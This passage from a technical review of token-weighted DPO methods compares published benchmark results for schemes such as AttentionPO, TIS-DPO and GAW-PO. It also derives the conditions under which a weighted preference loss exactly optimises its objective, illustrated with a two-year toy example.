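Uniform weights prevented the collapse and gave 5.9 of the 8.0 points gained over the untrained model. Even the random weights did better than every method in the main comparison, although that comparison used a larger β and mostly a lower learning rate.

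So much of the benefit comes from a smaller penalty on the rejected answer, wherever it falls. What matters is probably the balance between the two answers. If both had a weight of 0.489, the result would be ordinary DPO with a β about half as large, which would presumably collapse too. When only the rejected answer has that weight, the update is proportional to

0.489 × (push on the chosen answer − push on the rejected answer) + 0.511 × (push on the chosen answer).

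The first term has the form of an ordinary DPO update, and the second pushes in the same direction as fine-tuning on the chosen answer. The second term probably protects the chosen answer from likelihood displacement.

Placement accounts for the other 2.1 points. More than half of that lead comes from HumanEval+, and the average lead on the other ten benchmarks is 1.0 point. The HumanEval+ result also depends on details of the method. Dutulescu and colleagues tried sorting the chosen answers' gradients into groups and comparing each rejected token with every group's average. With four or eight groups the HumanEval+ score stayed at about 75.6, but with two it fell to 63.0, hardly better than with uniform weights. The overall average with two groups was 46.60, still 0.9 points above the uniform control. Placement therefore seems to help, but by an uncertain amount.

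The gap of 3.4 points between learned and random weights probably overstates how much it matters which tokens get which weights. The random weights vary more widely than the learned ones, and that variation may itself do harm, since random weights also did worse than uniform ones. A fairer comparison would shuffle the learned weights among the tokens of each answer, which would preserve their average and spread.

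Liu and colleagues also tested TIS-DPO with random weights, and their test appears to show a larger effect. The share of safe answers was 96.7% with estimated weights, 74.9% with equal weights and 21% with random ones. But they drew the random weights between −0.5 and 1.5, so about a quarter should have been negative. TIS-DPO's own weights are never negative, so the 21% result mainly reflects damage from reversed updates. The comparison with equal weights is fairer, but it doesn't hold each answer's total weight constant, and TIS-DPO can give much larger weights to the chosen answer.

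OTPO's results also depend mostly on total weight. When Li and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 48.1% with DPO, 52.6% with even weights that gave both answers the same total, and 53.4% with optimal transport. Equal totals thus accounted for 4.5 points of the gain. Equal totals also cut the average response length from 2,168 to 1,796, and the win rate without the length correction fell from 51.5% to 46.4%.

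The best evidence that the placement of weight matters comes from an experiment in which Huang and colleagues swapped the attention weights of their two Llama models. AttentionPO keeps the total weight of an answer fixed, so the swap mainly changed which tokens had the most weight.

| Model in training | Source of the attention | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruct | Itself | 60.8% | 52.1% |
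| Instruct | Base-SFT | 48.5% | 45.7% |
| Base-SFT | Itself | 21.6% | 49.7% |
| Base-SFT | Instruct | 27.0% | 58.2% |

Both models did better on these benchmarks with the stronger model's attention. With the weaker model's attention, the Instruct model fell slightly below its DPO baseline on AlpacaEval and well below it on Arena-Hard. The two sets of weights also differ in how concentrated they are, which may explain part of the effect, but differences of 5 to 12 points are hard to explain if the placement of the weights doesn't matter.

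### Would people mark the same words?

None of these papers seems to compare its weights with words that people marked. Liu and colleagues came closest by asking GPT-4 which words made a response harmless, then ranking each response's tokens by TIS-DPO weight. When the weights came from DPO-trained copies of the model, the words GPT-4 chose ranked at the 88th percentile on average, compared with the 78th for fine-tuned copies and the 69th for opposite instructions.

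Those ranks are well above the 50 expected by chance, and they follow the same order as the training results. But GPT-4 is likely to pick meaningful words such as "unethical" more often than "the" or "of". A formula that gave rare words more weight would therefore also beat chance, so it should have been a baseline. The test also covers only harmlessness, where the verdict often depends on a few words.

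AttentionPO's heaviest tokens are harder to interpret. Those with the highest average weights over the training data for the Base-SFT model include "True", "False", "Yes", "No" and "Neutral". When a task calls for a one-word label, a person would mark that same word. The averages don't show whether attention also gives a high weight to a wrong date in a long explanation.

The weights in GAW-PO's three published examples look sensible. One prompt asks for a list of drug combinations in JSON and nothing else. The rejected answer wraps the list in code-block markers and invents a combination from a gene and a laboratory technique. The opening marker and the first part of the gene's name get high weights, while the closing marker and the rest of the name get low ones. In another example, where the prompt doesn't forbid extra text, the opening marker gets a low weight.

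A person would probably mark the gene's whole name, so GAW-PO's weights could score poorly on span overlap even when they fall on the right error. The weights resemble the span loss in Training with Annotations, which puts most of the penalty for "Hong Kong" on "Hong". A fairer measure would be how often the heaviest token in an answer falls inside a human-marked span.

Researchers could run such a test on existing data from the rewrite study. It collected both a ranking and marked spans for the same pairs of answers, which is enough to calculate all three kinds of weight. The annotators rarely marked the same words, so even a perfect method would not match any one person closely.

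The estimated token weights probably agree with human marks more on tone, format and safety than on obscure facts, because the estimates depend on the ranked pairs and on what the model already knows. If the model doesn't know when a bridge opened, both of TIS-DPO's contrasting models may assign a wrong year as much probability as the right one, whereas an annotator can look up the date.

Huang and colleagues also tried something closer to explicit marks, asking Llama-3-8B-Instruct to divide each answer into short parts and rate the importance of each from 1 to 5. The model often failed to reproduce the answer accurately, which left only about 10,000 of the 60,000 training pairs, so they trained on these for five passes instead of one. Training with the ratings gave lower scores than training with attention on AlpacaEval (58.0% against 60.8%) and MT-Bench (6.89 against 7.19), but a higher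 score on Arena-Hard (61.4%, against 52.1% for attention and 54.0% for DPO).

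## What a weighted DPO loss optimises

Ordinary DPO is guaranteed to produce the policy that best balances reward against drift from the reference model, provided that judges choose as the Bradley–Terry model describes and the loss reaches its minimum on enough data. Token weights change the loss, and the guarantee then holds only for some kinds of weight.

### The derivation of token-weighted DPO

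AttentionPO's loss is called token-weighted DPO (TwDPO). Huang and colleagues derive it from an objective in which the policy maximises the expected value of

r(x, y) − β × (sum of w_t · a_t).

When every weight is 1, the second term averages out to β times the KL divergence, which gives the usual RLHF objective. For other weights, they define a weighted log-probability for each answer, the sum of w_t · log π(token t), and treat it as the log-probability of the answer under a new distribution π̃. The algebra of DPO then gives

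π̃(y | x) = π̃_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Solving for the reward and subtracting one answer's reward from the other's removes Z(x) and leaves the weighted loss.

The weak step is the claim that this formula gives the best policy. In DPO, the objective equals a constant minus β times a KL divergence between the policy and the formula. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two match, so the formula is optimal. In the weighted version, the logarithm contains π̃, but the average is still over answers sampled from π. The resulting term is not a KL divergence and can be negative, so matching the formula need not be optimal.

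Huang and colleagues acknowledge this, calling their policy "near-optimal" and the true optimum intractable. They prove an upper bound on the total variation distance between the two, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of answers. If answers from every policy involved average L tokens, the bound simplifies to 2√(δCL), where δ is the furthest any weight lies from 1 and C is the largest absolute log-ratio of any token.

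Total variation cannot exceed 1, so the limit is informative only if δCL is below 1/4. In the data for the Instruct model, chosen answers averaged 357 tokens, and the heaviest token held 9.15% of an answer's weight on average, about 33 times as much as a typical token. With weights like these, the limit is informative only if training changes every token's probability by less than about 0.002%. The proof works by showing that both policies are close to the ordinary DPO policy, so it gives a strong guarantee only when the weights make little difference.

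Dutulescu and colleagues make a weaker claim for GAW-PO. They call its loss a "contrastive surrogate", meaning that it separates good answers from bad ones but is not an exact counterpart of the RLHF objective. One reason they give is that a weighted log-ratio does not compare two normalised distributions. This does not by itself rule out exactness, because some weighted losses are exact. Their other reason is closer to the actual condition for exactness. They point out that β · w_t, which resembles a separate β for each token, is not a consistent function of the preceding text across chosen and rejected answers.

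### DPO as a value function

Deriving DPO one token at a time, as Rafailov and colleagues did in 2024, makes the condition clear. Let V_t be the value of a partial answer after token t, meaning the best policy's expected reward from there, minus the drift penalties still to come. V_0 is the value of the prompt alone, and V_T is the reward r(x, y) of the complete answer, which has T tokens.

At each step, the best policy weighs the value of each possible token against the penalty for drifting. The solution has the same form as DPO's formula for whole answers:

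π(token t) = π_ref(token t) · exp(V_t/β) / Z_t, with V_(t−1) = β log Z_t.

Taking logarithms gives

β · a_t = V_t − V_(t−1).

A token's log-ratio therefore measures how much the token improves or damages the prospects of the answer. Added over the whole answer, the intermediate values cancel:

β × (sum of a_t) = r(x, y) − V_0.

Both answers in a pair start from the same prompt, so V_0 cancels in the margin and leaves the DPO loss.

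This explains how DPO can locate an error from verdicts on whole answers. Even if the reward comes only at the end of the answer, the value drops as soon as the model writes "1957". Rafailov and colleagues also prove that DPO can represent any token-level reward, up to rearrangements that leave the judges' preferences unchanged.

If log-ratios record changes in value, searching for a probable answer should also find a good one. Rafailov and colleagues tested this with beam search, which extends several partial answers at once and keeps the most probable. On 256 summarisation prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge, keeping five partial answers instead of one raised the win rate by 10–15%. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, so the learned values were useful but became unreliable when the search was wider.

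### When the weighted loss is exact

Suppose the weight w_t depends only on the prompt and the tokens before position t. Every candidate for the next token then has the same weight, so the only change is that β becomes β · w_t at that position. The same steps give

β · w_t · a_t = V_t − V_(t−1),

β × (sum of w_t · a_t) = r(x, y) − V_0.

The values differ from those in ordinary DPO, but they cancel in the same way, and the weighted loss is exact for the weighted objective. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) proposes weights of this kind, with smaller weights for tokens later in the answer.

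The weights must also be positive. At a position with a weight of 0, there is no penalty for moving away from the reference policy, so the best policy puts all its probability on the best token. The masked log-ratio then doesn't show how much worse the other tokens were. The exact case therefore excludes masks, however well they work. If two answers begin with the same words, those words need the same weights in both, which rules out methods that reweight only the rejected answer.

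Now let the weight depend on the candidate token itself. The best policy maximises the average of V_t − β · w_t · a_t over the candidates. Raising a token's probability also raises its log-ratio, which adds −β · w_t to the effect of the change. At the optimum, no shift of probability between candidates helps, so

V_t − β · w_t · a_t − β · w_t

must be the same for all of them. Averaging over the policy's choices shows that this constant is V_(t−1) − β · w̄_t, where w̄_t is the policy's expected weight at that position. Rearranging gives

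β · w_t · a_t = V_t − V_(t−1) + β(w̄_t − w_t),

β × (sum of w_t · a_t) = r(x, y) − V_0 + β × (sum of (w̄_t − w_t)).

The last term is the residual. It differs between the chosen and rejected answers, so it doesn't cancel, and the loss leaves it out.

### A check with two possible years

Suppose a model has written "It opened in" and can add only "1937" or "1957". The reference model gives each year a probability of 50%, β is 0.5, and the reward for the right year is 1 point higher. Under the Bradley–Terry model, judges then choose the right year 73% of the time. The table compares the policy that minimises the loss with the best policy for the weighted objective.

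| Weights | Weight of "1937" | Weight of "1957" | Probability of "1937" at the loss minimum | Probability of "1937" under the best policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary DPO | 1 | 1 | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| Set by position | 2 | 2 | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| Set by the word | 1 | 2 | 77.2% | 85.4% |

The two policies differ only when the weight depends on the word. Under the best policy for that case, the log-ratios are 0.536 for "1937" and −1.232 for "1957", so the weighted margin is 0.5 × (1 × 0.536 + 2 × 1.232) = 1.5. Of this margin, 1 comes from the reward difference and 0.5 from the gap between the residuals, which are 0.073 for "1937" and −0.427 for "1957" because the expected weight is 1.146.

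The mismatch isn't necessarily a flaw in the loss, because the weighted objective is a poor description of what anyone wants when the weights depend on the word. If the two years earned equal rewards, the loss would correctly leave the policy at 50%. The best policy for the weighted objective would instead give "1937" a probability of 65.3%, because the weighted penalty is negative there, so drifting from the reference policy increases the objective.

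The table also shows that giving an error more weight can suppress it less. At the minimum of the loss, the wrong year keeps a probability of 22.8% with a weight of 2, compared with 11.9% under ordinary DPO. The weight doubles the contribution of the year's log-ratio, so a smaller change in that ratio is enough to match the judges' choices. Huang and colleagues describe the same effect in their objective, which holds important tokens closer to the reference model. They defend it as protection against over-optimising the tokens that affect the reward most.

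### Annotators' marks depend on the word

Weights based on annotators' marks depend on the chosen word, since an annotator who marked "1957" would not have marked "1937". They often depend on later text as well. For example, an annotator may mark an early claim because the next paragraph contradicts it. The policy could then change the penalty on an early word by changing what it writes afterwards, so even the formula with the residual no longer applies. AttentionPO's weights and RLHF-V's normaliser also depend on the whole answer.

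A detector could supply weights that keep the loss exact if it estimated, before each word, how likely an error was at that point. Both years would then get a high weight, because dates are easy to get wrong. But a higher weight would also keep the policy closer to the reference model on those words, as the table shows for weights set by position, so a method that satisfies the theory can still be less useful than one that doesn't.

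### Other token-level derivations

A loss can come from a token-level derivation without giving tokens different weights. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, derived a method called TDPO by choosing each token on the assumption that the reference model would write the rest of the answer. Their formula has a separate Z for every partial answer, and these do not cancel between two responses that have diverged. They removed them by measuring each token against the average token the reference model would choose. This adds a term to the loss:

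m = β × (log-ratio of the chosen response − log-ratio of the rejected response) + β × (D of the chosen response − D of the rejected response).

D is the KL divergence from the reference model to the policy, computed over all possible next tokens at each position and summed over the response. The derivation by Rafailov and colleagues does not include this term because it assumes that the optimal policy writes the rest of the response.

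In practice, Zeng and colleagues multiplied the new term by 0.5 and let only the rejected response's D affect the gradient, which limits drift on rejected text. On Anthropic's HH data, this version scored 67.3% on their accuracy measure, compared with 59.4% for DPO, and 4.92 on a measure of how varied its answers were, compared with 3.20. TDPO did worse than DPO in Huang and colleagues' tests with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where it won 37.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, 11.3 points fewer.

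TIS-DPO adds token weights to TDPO, and its proof shows why it matters whether a weight depends on the token or only on its position. Liu and colleagues define a token's weight by its reward, so the weight has to change with the token. To find the best policy, however, they assume that the weight depends only on the position, which lets them complete the derivation but contradicts their definition.

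*TGDPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead divides each token's reward by its weight and leaves the drift penalty unchanged, so the penalty remains a true KL divergence and the best policy has an exact formula. However, the logarithm of Z_t is then multiplied by a weight that differs between tokens, so it doesn't cancel, and removing it requires a separate theoretical result.

Dividing the reward by the weight also means that adding the same constant to every reward can change the best policy. With weights of 1 and 2 and β at 0.5, rewards of 1 and 0 for the two years give "1937" a probability of 88.1%. Adding 1 to both rewards raises that to 95.3%, although the judges' preferences are the same.

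*Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One* (2025) places TDPO, TIS-DPO and *SparsePO* (2024) in a single family of losses. *SparsePO* learns token weights for both the reward and the drift penalty. Whether a loss in this family is exact depends on what determines its weights, so the shared form does not guarantee exactness.

### Why an inexact loss can still work

However it is derived, a weighted loss only rescales each token's part of the DPO gradient. If the weights were positive and the tokens' gradients were independent, a small step that lowered the weighted loss would also lower the ordinary DPO loss. Tokens share parameters, so this is not guaranteed, but positive weights still make serious failure less likely.

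Training also rarely reaches the minimum in the two-year example. That calculation assumes that judges choose "1957" 27% of the time, but a preference dataset usually contains only one verdict per pair. The policy can then keep lowering the loss by widening the margin, so the result depends on how strong each update is and when the updates fade. During training, an error with a weight of 2 is pushed twice as hard as a neighbour with a weight of 1. Designers of weighting schemes want this effect, but the same weights have the opposite effect at the minimum. The case for weighting therefore rests more on experiments than on the derivation.

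### Normalised weights and the effective β

Scaling every weight has the same effect as scaling β, so two methods with the same published β may train very differently if one normalises its weights to average 1 and the other to sum to 1.

Huang and colleagues tried both weights that average 1 and weights that sum to 1 across an answer. Their main method uses the first, with a β of 0.005. For the second, they raised β to 2.0 to compensate for the smaller weights. In a 357-token answer, the average token then has an effective β of 2.0/357, or about 0.0056, which is close to the main method's value. But this effective β depends on length, falling from 0.02 in a 100-token answer to 0.002 in a 1,000-token one.

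When the weights added up to 1, the Arena-Hard win rate was 7.5 points lower and the MT-Bench score 0.4 lower, but the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate was 1.2 points higher. Huang and colleagues suspect that this version teaches the model to maximise the average reward per token instead of the total. Dividing by a total over the finished answer also makes every weight depend on text the model has not yet written, so even weights based only on position would no longer belong to the exact case.
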